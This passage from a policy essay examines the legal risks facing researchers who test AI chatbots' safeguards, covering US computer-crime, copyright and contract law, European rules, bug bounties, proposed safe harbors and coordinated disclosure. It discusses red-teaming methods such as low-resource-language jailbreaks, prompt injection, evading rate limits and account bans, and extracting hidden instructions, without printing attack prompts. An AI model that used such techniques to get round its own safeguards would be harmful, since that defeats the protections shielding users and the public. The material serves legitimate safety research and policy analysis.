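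A ban puts the team at much greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had acted without authorization when it kept collecting data from Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. If the developer suspended the language team and told it in writing to stop, opening a new account in a student's name to finish the last four languages would be the most legally dangerous step in the study.

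A researcher who defeats a CFAA claim can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeals court found that hiQ Labs probably didn't violate the CFAA by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, another judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against the company.

### What does the Justice Department's policy leave out?

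In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability," work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The department also told prosecutors not to bring cases based only on a breach of a public website's terms, an instruction that covers studies like the one in *Sandvig*.

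Some of the language team's 300 requests ask for malicious software, and a translation that reliably gets it could reasonably count as a vulnerability under the definition. Other requests test whether the chatbot repeats ethnic slurs in Khmer that it refuses to repeat in English. Repeating them would show bias, which is hard to describe as a security flaw. The policy would therefore clearly cover only part of the study, even though the team would be doing the same work with the same account throughout.

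The department's computer crime section has since written to the Copyright Office in strong support of AI research that goes beyond security, according to NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), but the letter did not change the policy. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still charge someone under its own computer-crime law. A future attorney general could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

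Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly getting a model to generate certain content, especially some kinds of images, can itself be a crime, and that a company's promise not to sue does not protect researchers from prosecution. The language team should leave out prompts that ask for such content.

### Why did the Copyright Office refuse an exemption?

Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumvention, which means getting past a digital lock on a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting it. The ban can cover locks on software, since software is copyrighted. *Unbalanced Interests*, from NYU's Engelberg Center, explains that the law has exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, but no general exception for fair use.

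A copyright owner who wins can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the language team's 12,000 prompts counted as an act, damages would be between $2.4 million and $30 million. A court probably wouldn't count them that way, and the law exempts a nonprofit university from damages if it had no reason to think it was breaking the law. The criminal penalties don't apply to nonprofit educational institutions. But a university lawyer who reads the statute is likely to calculate the possible damages and may advise against the study.

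Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201's ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to interfere with lawful uses during the next three years, according to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

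For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to research biases in generative AI models. His supporters thought this was too narrow, and he agreed to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which also included discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. The language study would have fit this definition. The supporters included HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group. Researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford also took part, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, attended a meeting with the Copyright Office alongside the council that August. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they wanted protection for research "not limited to security or safety."

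Most of the opponents were groups with an interest in protecting other digital locks. NTIA lists trade associations for films, music, video games and news publishers, two bodies that license the locks on video discs, and an association of app makers. The opponents argued that the supporters had neither shown that section 1201 was harming research nor made clear which locks were at issue. They also raised safety concerns.

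NTIA, the telecommunications agency the Register has to consult, supported an exemption modeled on the existing one for security research. But it doubted that section 1201 covered several of the techniques supporters described. NTIA wanted the Register to say so explicitly if she agreed, because the uncertainty itself burdened important research.

Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter recommended against the proposed DMCA exemption for AI bias research in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress accepted her advice. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she attributed the harms to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to section 1201. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes the final rule's conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns."

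Her reasoning holds up well for the language study, because the developer could still have suspended the team for breaking its terms even if the Librarian had granted the exemption. According to Law360, the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the agencies split because NTIA looks at policy while her office looks at what section 1201 allows it to do. In its recommendation, *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office added that Congress or other agencies might act on such issues.

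The refusal also helped researchers. According to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*, the ruling means that three common techniques do not violate section 1201: prompt injection (slipping in instructions that override the developer's), getting around rate limits, and registering again after a ban. This is much of what NTIA had asked for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* suggests that researchers may now have legal grounds to argue that a company's threats over these techniques are baseless. But section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption to study a model, and the Office's view does not affect the CFAA or contracts.

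The table applies the three kinds of US law to things the language team might do. The entries are a reading of the rules above, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| What the team does | Contract | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends harmful requests in Hausa from its own paid account | Breach, unless the developer has agreed | Weak claim after *Van Buren* | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
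| Gets around a rate limit by using several accounts | Breach | Unsettled | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Registers again after a ban and a warning letter | Breach | Strongest claim | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Breaks the encryption on a downloaded app to study its filter | Probable breach | Weak claim, since the team owns the device | Probable violation, unless the security research exemption applies |

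The existing exemption for security research covers programs running on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, such as a phone. If the program runs on somebody else's computer, the researcher needs authorization from that computer's owner or operator. A chatbot runs on the developer's servers, so a team that needed the exemption to test it would first need the developer's permission.

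### Is anyone asking again for 2027?

The next Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and petitions for new ones were due on August 24, 2026. Two months later, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It grouped the contested and new requests into ten classes and invited comments on them until March 2027.

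It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the AI research request. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, mentioned the failed petition in spring 2026 when it asked developers which issues to prioritize. Gayed (2026), in an investment newsletter titled *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, mentions classes for captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. None of these concerns AI research, but the newsletter doesn't name all ten classes. If none of the others does either, researchers will have to wait for the round that ends in 2030 or persuade Congress to change the law.

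Academics who build AI models are better off under these rules than academics who test them. The Office plans to renew the exemptions that let researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks on books and films for text and data mining. Gayed reports that the Office has confirmed researchers may use these exemptions to compile data for training AI models.

### What if the team learns a secret?

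The language team has so far relied on what the chatbot would write to any customer. US trade secret law poses little threat to this kind of work because it allows people to learn a secret through reverse engineering or independent discovery. Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions is riskier. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor that it accused of doing this through prompt injection. It alleged theft of trade secrets and violations of the CFAA and section 1201, four months after the Copyright Office had given its view of prompt injection. A lawsuit between rivals shows little about how a court would treat a university, but it shows that a company may sue under several laws at once.

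Confidentiality is a more realistic problem for academics, since those who accept early access or work as contracted assessors usually have to agree to it. Suppose an engineer tells the language team that the developer never tested its safeguards in Khmer. If the team has signed a nondisclosure agreement that covers the conversation, publishing this information would breach the agreement. Without an agreement, the team could still face a trade secret claim if the information qualifies as a trade secret and the team knew the engineer had a duty to keep it confidential.

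Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't protect them if they publish the secret in a journal article. The team can reduce this risk by negotiating what it may publish before it sees any confidential material. A university can also keep the people who sign confidentiality agreements apart from those running the outside study, much as METR separates its team inside Anthropic from its other researchers. That separation is easier for an organization of METR's size than for a professor with two students.

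### Would the team be safer in Europe?

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer program or data a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. The act has no defense for research in the public interest. The crime requires that the researcher isn't entitled to the access, lacks consent from someone who is, and knows this. A team that has read terms forbidding its tests would find it harder to deny knowing, although it can argue that the developer consented to the access by selling it a chatbot account.

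In December 2025, the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities. If the wording stayed that narrow, the defense would have the same gap as the American policy. It would leave out researchers who report harmful model outputs, such as a slur in Khmer, because these are not vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

A 2013 directive requires EU countries to make it a crime to access a computer system without right by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under its introductory text, a breach of terms of service should not be the only basis for a prosecution, which is close to the result in *Sandvig*. But each country writes its own criminal law, so a project with partners in Berlin and Madrid has to check both German and Spanish law.

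EU law also gives the lawful user of a copy of a computer program the right to observe, study and test how it works, and a contract cannot take this right away. UK law has a similar rule. This is stronger protection than the American team has, but it was designed for software on the user's own machine. A customer who sends messages to a chatbot never receives a copy of the model, so the right may not apply. EU trade secret law also allows people to study and test a publicly available product unless they have a valid legal duty not to, but a developer would probably argue that its terms create such a duty.

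A European team that tests an American chatbot may have to worry about both European and American law, since the developer can choose where to sue.

### Does fear stop research?

In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits and suspensions. The letter shows that many people who follow the subject share the concern, but it isn't evidence that they had abandoned any studies, because people could sign without having planned one.

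Longpre and colleagues describe the effects in more detail, drawing on informal discussions among themselves and with peers. Some researchers waited until others had tried a method without getting into trouble. Others shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or chose milder problems, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images. The group acknowledges that its sample is skewed toward people who went ahead with their research. Missing those who were too afraid to continue would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the group was also campaigning for a remedy, so it had a reason to emphasize the harm.

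Few academics, if any, have been sued for testing the safety of an AI model. The paper's closest example comes from the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, so this is weak evidence that it would pursue a graduate student. Still, it shows that a developer can describe persistent questioning of its model as hacking when its interests are at stake.

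Social media research offers clearer precedents. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with data from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. The commission publicly denied that the settlement required the move. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, accusing it of breaking X's terms by scraping data. A federal judge dismissed the case eight months later, in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

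Researchers have also faced pressure for taking part in the copyright exemption process. In the 2024 round, some academics described their text-mining work in support of a wider exemption. A publishers' association then wrote to them demanding details of how they protected copyrighted material, citing a rule that lets copyright owners make such requests if they are reasonable. The association said it was contacting them because of their statements to the Copyright Office. NTIA called the timing, targeting and tone of the letters "disturbing" and warned that the process works only if people can give evidence without fear of reprisal.

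However, fear of these terms and laws clearly hasn't stopped research on ways around commercial models' safeguards. Longpre and colleagues cite dozens of papers on the subject, including the work on less common languages, and describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

A small risk of a lawsuit can still deter a researcher who can't spread it across many projects. Suppose a study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend. The average cost is only $500 per study, and a university with hundreds of such projects could treat it as overhead. A doctoral student using her own account faces the whole $500,000 if the university declines to help her, and she can't insure against it for $500. Account suspension is less frightening but much more likely, and losing access for four months could make her miss a conference deadline or drop a chapter of her thesis.

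The best-supported conclusion is that fear changes which studies people do and which products they examine. Longpre and colleagues found that most testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own machines without an account that could be suspended. The language team might likewise leave out the chatbot whose owner suspends accounts most readily. Hausa speakers who use that chatbot would then know the least about whether its safeguards work.

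## What would a safe harbor for safety research protect?

Many organizations offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in their systems in good faith. General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service all do this, according to HackerOne. The team testing a chatbot in Hausa and Khmer needs a broader version, because many of its findings would be harmful answers rather than security flaws, and it is more likely to lose its account than to be sued.

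In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Both would cover tests of any behavior the developer's usage policy bans, including the team's requests for Khmer slurs and malicious software.

### Two promises and an outside referee

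Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would treat the research as authorized access under the CFAA and bring no copyright claim under section 1201. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the tests, but only for the research. If someone else sued the researchers, the developer would make it known that they had acted in good faith. The copyright promise matters less now than in early 2024, because the Copyright Office has since found that some research methods do not violate section 1201. Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* lists jailbreak prompts among them.

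In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the developer had listed, avoid disrupting them, respect users' privacy and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Protection would depend on what the researchers did, which they might have to justify in court afterward. A company that disliked the language team's results could still accuse the team of bad faith, but the accusation alone wouldn't remove the protection.

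Accounts are harder to protect because a developer has to distinguish researchers from criminals when both send harmful requests. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to do this, which a developer could combine.

One option is to let a university, nonprofit or government body vet researchers in place of the developer. The organization would receive its own access keys, decide which researchers could use them, and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might accept only a few partners or leave out its critics. They suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the partners.

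The other is for researchers to register a study before it starts and appeal if the developer suspends them. The language team would submit its members' names, its access key, its timetable and the sensitive topics it planned to cover. If the developer's software flagged the account after 7,200 prompts, an employee would look up the registration and check whether the team belonged to a recognized institution, whether the prompts matched the plan, and whether the team had broken the disclosure rules. If the developer still had doubts, it could suspend the account and contact the team's supervisor. The team could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

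Longpre and colleagues suggest a limit of about 30 days for an appeal, which is better than no limit but long enough that a researcher could miss a conference deadline. When nobody seems to be in danger, the developer could slow the account during the appeal instead of closing it.

### What have developers adopted?

OpenAI came closest to the legal half of the proposal in 2024, when it extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety. Cohere, a smaller developer, explicitly allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

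Anthropic has kept to the narrower kind of promise. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) commits the company not to sue researchers who, in its "sole determination," make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The policy covers conventional security flaws and excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, but this does not commit the company to leaving the sender's account alone. If the language team tested Claude, its study would fall outside the policy.

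Anthropic does authorize some people to attack its safeguards. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. Participants apply to join, receive free access to a model for testing, and work on a set of biological questions that Anthropic supplies. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The program probably makes Claude safer, but academics need to publish their findings, and it doesn't give them the right to do so.

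OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers, for example, hidden text on a web page that makes an AI agent leak its user's private information, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives the example of a model that uses rude language. OpenAI won't pay for these, but that doesn't mean it would sue. For biological jailbreaks, OpenAI has a private program that pays up to $50,000. An earlier round required a nondisclosure agreement, according to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

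Bounties reward findings a company wants, but a safe harbor also has to protect findings the company would rather not see, including those it considers trivial. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have controlled outside research more tightly than the safe harbor proposal would allow. For example, OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which projects to give them.

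### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor for AI research in January that any of its customers can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome." A chatbot that refuses to repeat a slur in English but repeats it in Khmer has produced an unintended outcome, so this wording closes the gap left by the Justice Department's policy on security research.

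A company that adopts the statement agrees not to sue or report researchers for this work, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with the work. This exemption would give a suspended researcher a good argument against the suspension, but the statement doesn't expressly promise to keep accounts open, and it includes no appeals process. The statement therefore provides most of Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbor but little of their technical one.

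HackerOne rightly advises its customers not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection after the fact. Companies often reserve both powers for themselves. However, new HackerOne programs include its older safe harbor for security research by default, while companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version also doesn't add any systems to the list that a company invites people to test.

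The biggest gap may be adoption. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but the platform's May 2026 record for Anthropic (2026) marks only the security safe harbor as adopted and leaves the AI field blank. Anthropic was closing the program that the record covers, and its replacement may have different settings. The blank field doesn't show that Anthropic refused the AI safe harbor, but a university lawyer couldn't rely on it as evidence of protection.

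### Europe's promise to selected evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has terms for outside evaluators that are stronger than any of these company policies in several ways. The text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. To monitor a model after release, a company that signs the code must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

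- the most capable version on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned
- the model's written reasoning, if available
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model

The company must publish its criteria for assessing applications. It may set stricter criteria, or admit fewer people, for the more sensitive kinds of access. It doesn't have to provide any of this for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer when compared with one already assessed for the same risk.

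Signatories also agree to examine an evaluator's results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and not to train models on the evaluator's prompts or the answers without permission. Otherwise, a developer could train its model to refuse the language team's 300 requests and leave the rest of the problem in Hausa unsolved. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program, by contrast, agree that Anthropic may use everything they submit, indefinitely, for purposes that include developing models.

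The code rules out both legal and technical retaliation for testing or publishing, so it covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they:

1. don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission
2. don't deliberately access or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and handle anything they come across properly
3. don't deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
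4. don't use their findings to threaten anyone
5. follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities

The company writes the procedure mentioned in the fifth condition, but under the code it can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

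These terms protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted. If the language team buys an ordinary account and starts testing, they don't protect it. Even an accepted team would have trouble getting its whole study covered, because the access is for monitoring systemic risk. Testing requests for malicious software might qualify, but testing Khmer slurs probably wouldn't.

The code binds only companies that sign it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks companies have a strong incentive to sign because signing makes compliance easier, but a company that doesn't sign might make no promise to researchers. The experts who led the drafting expected the act's systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

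Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An evaluator who loses her account can't use these powers herself. The terms for evaluators don't name anyone to hear her appeal, or specify how many evaluators are "adequate." She could complain to the EU's AI Office and hope it takes up her case. The drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which suggests they didn't think it had enough people to enforce the rules well.

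The table compares the proposal with the promises that resemble it.

| Promise | Covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards? | Who decides whether the research qualifies | Protection for accounts | When researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Not the company alone; a court if necessary | Reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, with an appeal | Usually 90 days after reporting |
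| HackerOne's AI statement | Yes | Not the company alone, under HackerOne's guidance | No express promise | No deadline given |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | No | Anthropic | No express promise | After written notice from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's safety bounty | Yes, for accepted participants | Anthropic chooses participants | Free access for authorized testing | Only with Anthropic's consent |
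| EU code | Yes, for accepted evaluators and systemic risks | Company, under published criteria | No technical retaliation | After 30 business days at most, with exceptions |

### Reporting a flaw that several models share

All these arrangements depend on some form of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell the company about a flaw and give it time to respond before they publish. Security researchers have long worked this way, but AI models complicate each step. HackerOne cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI, among the recommendations behind its safe harbor.

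Suppose the language team finds that a chatbot answers 60% of harmful requests when they begin with a polite opening in Hausa, up from 5% without it. The team reports this to the developer on Monday, March 1, 2027. A useful report would give the exact model version, the test dates, the prompts, the success rate and the number of attempts. A model's answers vary, so a single screenshot would show that the failure can happen but not how often.

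The waiting period starts on the date of the report. Under the EU code's limit, the developer could hold up publication until about April 12, leaving holidays aside. Under the usual 90-day rule, the team would wait until May 30. Under Anthropic's security policy, which doesn't cover this kind of flaw, the team would wait for written notice. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but an open-ended wait gives the company more control than coordination requires.

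The deadline for publishing a flaw shouldn't depend on a complete fix. A programmer can often repair a conventional bug and show that the attack no longer works, but retraining a chatbot might only reduce an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%. If researchers had to wait for zero, they might never publish. They could instead repeat the test at the deadline and report both success rates.

The team should also warn other developers, since attacks developed on one model often work on others. Anthropic asks researchers to report a shared security flaw separately to each affected company, and promises never to restrict such reports. But the nondisclosure agreement for its safety bounty bars participants from revealing jailbreaks outside the program without Anthropic's consent, and the published terms make no exception for warning another developer. Bounty terms should include that exception,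 because the other company's customers are also at risk.

Warning several companies about a flaw increases a researcher's legal risk, since one may offer a safe harbor and another may threaten to sue. GitHub's security program lets it pass the substance of a report to an affected third party, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the third party to commit not to take legal action. GitHub shares the researcher's identity only with her written permission. A neutral clearinghouse could do the same for AI, so that a team would write one report instead of six and no developer would hear about its flaws from a competitor.

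When the deadline arrives, the team publishes the flaw, the companies' responses and enough of the method for others to check the result. The team should also say if a company ignored the report.

### Four hard cases

A student with no institution is easy to cover with a legal safe harbor but harder to cover with a technical one. Suppose a Hausa speaker who has left university runs a smaller version of the study from home. If protection from lawsuits depends on conduct, she doesn't need a professor to qualify. But in Longpre and colleagues' scheme, the first check on a flagged account is whether it belongs to a recognized institution. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, is on their list of possible institutions and could review her plan and vouch for her. If she has no sponsor, the developer might reasonably limit how many prompts she can send, but it should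 still give her a reason and a way to appeal if it closes her account.

A finding can also be too dangerous to publish in full. Suppose a team discovers a prompt that gets detailed answers to 41 of 50 questions about making a biological weapon. Nobody should publish the prompt or the answers while the prompt works, and perhaps not afterward, because the prompt may work on other models. The safe harbor should require the team to withhold that material but still let it publish the score, the model versions it tested, the date it told the developer and the result of a retest. A government AI institute could hold the full record and confirm that the public summary is accurate.

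Someone also has to decide when the danger justifies a longer delay. The EU code allows an extension in exceptional cases, but doesn't specify who decides which cases are exceptional. As with redactions, an outside body would be a better judge than the developer, and each extension should expire unless somebody renews it and gives reasons.

Tests that involve real users' data need stricter limits. A team studying whether a malicious web page can make an AI assistant forward private email should use accounts it created itself and filled with invented messages. The team can then measure how often the attack works without opening anyone's mail, so there is no reason for a safe harbor to protect a team that uses real inboxes.

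But sometimes real data appears unexpectedly. Suppose a chatbot responds to an odd prompt with a stranger's name, phone number and medical condition. Longpre and colleagues would have the researchers stop, report the problem immediately and delete every copy. The EU code is slightly more flexible because it lets evaluators collect what is necessary and delete it as soon as legally feasible. The researchers will need evidence if the developer denies the leak, so they could keep the prompt, the time and a copy with the personal details blacked out. Even if the developer promises not to sue, it can't waive the stranger's own rights.

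In the last case, a rival developer says that it is doing research. Excluding all competitors would be a mistake, because they have the money and skill to find flaws that a university would miss. Protection should depend on how the rival uses the output. Sending 12 million prompts and training its next model on the answers is copying a product, but sending 12,000, reporting the flaws and publishing a comparison is safety research, even if the rival is pleased to embarrass the other company.

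HackerOne's statement sets roughly the same limit. It lists duplicating a system to create a competing product as conduct that may fall outside good faith, and it covers only research that people report to the system's owner, so a rival that kept its findings to itself would get no protection. The language team might want to train a small program to recognize harmful answers. A safe harbor should explicitly allow researchers to train tools for detecting or measuring flaws, as long as they don't use the developer's output to build a general chatbot.

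### Would a safe harbor protect the wrong people?

The most obvious worry is that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection applies only to people who can later show they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. A criminal who attacks a hospital with malware written by a chatbot can't show that, so the safe harbor gives him no defense. This reply works well for lawsuits because they come after the event.

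It is less convincing for accounts, because closing an account can stop an attack in progress. Someone might register a fake study of ransomware, or steal a real researcher's key, and gain a few extra hours while the developer checks. This risk is limited, since a technical safe harbor doesn't oblige the developer to turn off its filters or make the model answer. The developer should also keep the right to suspend an account immediately if it has evidence of danger to other people, such as malware aimed at a real company. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal needs to engage more fully with counterarguments and needs more evidence on these trade-offs. Some developers could supply evidence by trying a safe harbor for a year and reporting how often anyone abused it.

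Developers may also object to the work involved. Anthropic has received thousands of applications for research credit in a single week, and checking that many studies in advance would take a lot of staff. Registration reduces the work because the developer needs to check only the registered studies whose accounts are flagged. If it flags 10,000 accounts a month and 60 of them match a registration, the extra checks would take 20 hours at 20 minutes each. The developer would examine some of those 60 anyway, and it could handle the other 9,940 as before. Vetting by outside organizations would save the developer more time, but those organizations would have to do the work and accept some of the blame for mistakes.

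The remaining objection, that a company can't protect researchers from prosecutors or third parties, is largely right. A company can announce that it has authorized a kind of testing, which would make it harder to argue that the language team accessed its computers without authorization. But it can't legalize generating images that criminal law bans, or stop another company from suing if an AI agent under test damages something on that company's website. A promise to tell the court that the researchers acted in good faith might help them win, but they would still have to pay for a lawyer.

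Governments could reduce the risk of prosecution without new legislation. Longpre and colleagues suggest policy statements like the Justice Department's promise not to charge good-faith security researchers. HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how that policy applies to AI, and Cohen told CyberScoop that the current wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." A clearer statement would be useful and quick to issue, but no more binding than the existing policy.

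### What would a statute add?

Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) has called a safe harbor for good-faith research a top priority for policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. A company can improve its own terms, but it can't supply several things the language team needs.

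A statute could cover every large developer, whereas voluntary promises leave researchers least protected at the companies that refuse to make them. Those may be the companies that most need outside scrutiny. The law should also apply the rules in force when a study began. Anthropic may change its disclosure policy at any time. Flaws already reported stay under the old version, but a team halfway through a study has no such assurance.

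A court or independent body should decide whether research is protected, based on the researchers' conduct. Protection should cover research into harmful and discriminatory output as well as security flaws. A team would qualify if it tested in order to find or reduce harm, took reasonable care to avoid causing any, and followed the disclosure rules. The law could let independent researchers register with a public body, so that nobody would need a university's or a developer's permission to be protected.

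Congress could give those researchers a defense against criminal charges and third-party lawsuits, which is protection a developer can't promise. Congress would have to specify whether the defense also applied to state computer-crime laws, since otherwise a state prosecutor could bring a case that a federal prosecutor couldn't. Research involving illegal sexual images should remain outside the general defense and require a separate license, with strict rules on who may do it and how they store the material. People should still be able to sue a researcher who misuses their private data.

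The law would also have to override contracts. Terms that forbid protected testing should be unenforceable, as should terms that delay publication beyond a fixed deadline without an outside body's approval. Contracted assessors could still agree to protect trade secrets they learn inside a company, but a developer couldn't use the ordinary terms of a chatbot account to stop researchers from disclosing a flaw that any customer could discover.

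Researchers would need a remedy that arrives in time. If a lawsuit costs $500,000 to defend, a defense that succeeds only at trial won't reassure a doctoral student, so judges should be able to dismiss covered cases early and make the company pay her legal costs. When a developer suspends a researcher's account, the financial loss may be only a few hundred dollars, so damages would do little to deter a large developer or save the study. The law should require the developer to give its reasons promptly and should allow an independent reviewer to order it to restore access within days.

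## How can regulation secure access and resources without burdening universities?

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need models to study and computing power to study them. Universities that release their own models also need assurance that regulators won't treat them like OpenAI. Lawmakers can exempt research from rules written for companies, require companies to share what they know with researchers, and pay for computing power.

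### When does a university count as a developer?

Suppose a university in Ohio downloads an open-weight model that a company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The researchers fine-tune it to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, then post the new weights online so that others can check their work. If the model has 400 billion parameters and they train it on a billion tokens, the fine-tuning takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations (six per parameter for each token), or 0.002% of what the company used.

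The EU AI Act could apply to this team because people in Europe can download the weights, but it has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Both protect the team while the model stays in the laboratory. Once the weights are online, Article 2(8) may no longer apply, and the team would struggle to claim that research is the model's only purpose when any company can build a product on it. A free release can still count as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and lawyers could argue about when a university's work is commercial.

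In practice, a computing threshold protects the team better. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For this model, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations, almost 17,000 times what the Ohio team used.

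Universities that train models from scratch come closer to the regulatory thresholds. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixteenth of the American threshold, but a successor trained with twice as many operations would cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

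Almost no university could train a model that reaches the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Doing so would take roughly 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, assuming the chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. It is less clear whether a university that fine-tunes an existing model would cross the threshold, because New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill both add the computation used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run.

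The final text of New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use." The Ohio team used very little, so it probably doesn't qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, lacks that phrase, so a cautious lawyer might count the computing power from the company's training run toward the university's total. Congress could remove the doubt by counting only the computing power that a developer used itself.

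A university that qualified as a frontier developer could also count as a large one. New York's threshold is annual revenue above $500 million. Many research universities take in more than that from tuition, grants and hospitals, so a university could face the same duties as Anthropic without selling any AI. The FRONTIER Act's additional test of $1 billion in AI spending over three years fits universities much better. But the bill would let the government fine frontier developers of any size up to $1 million a day for breaking its transparency rules, while New York's fines apply only to large ones.

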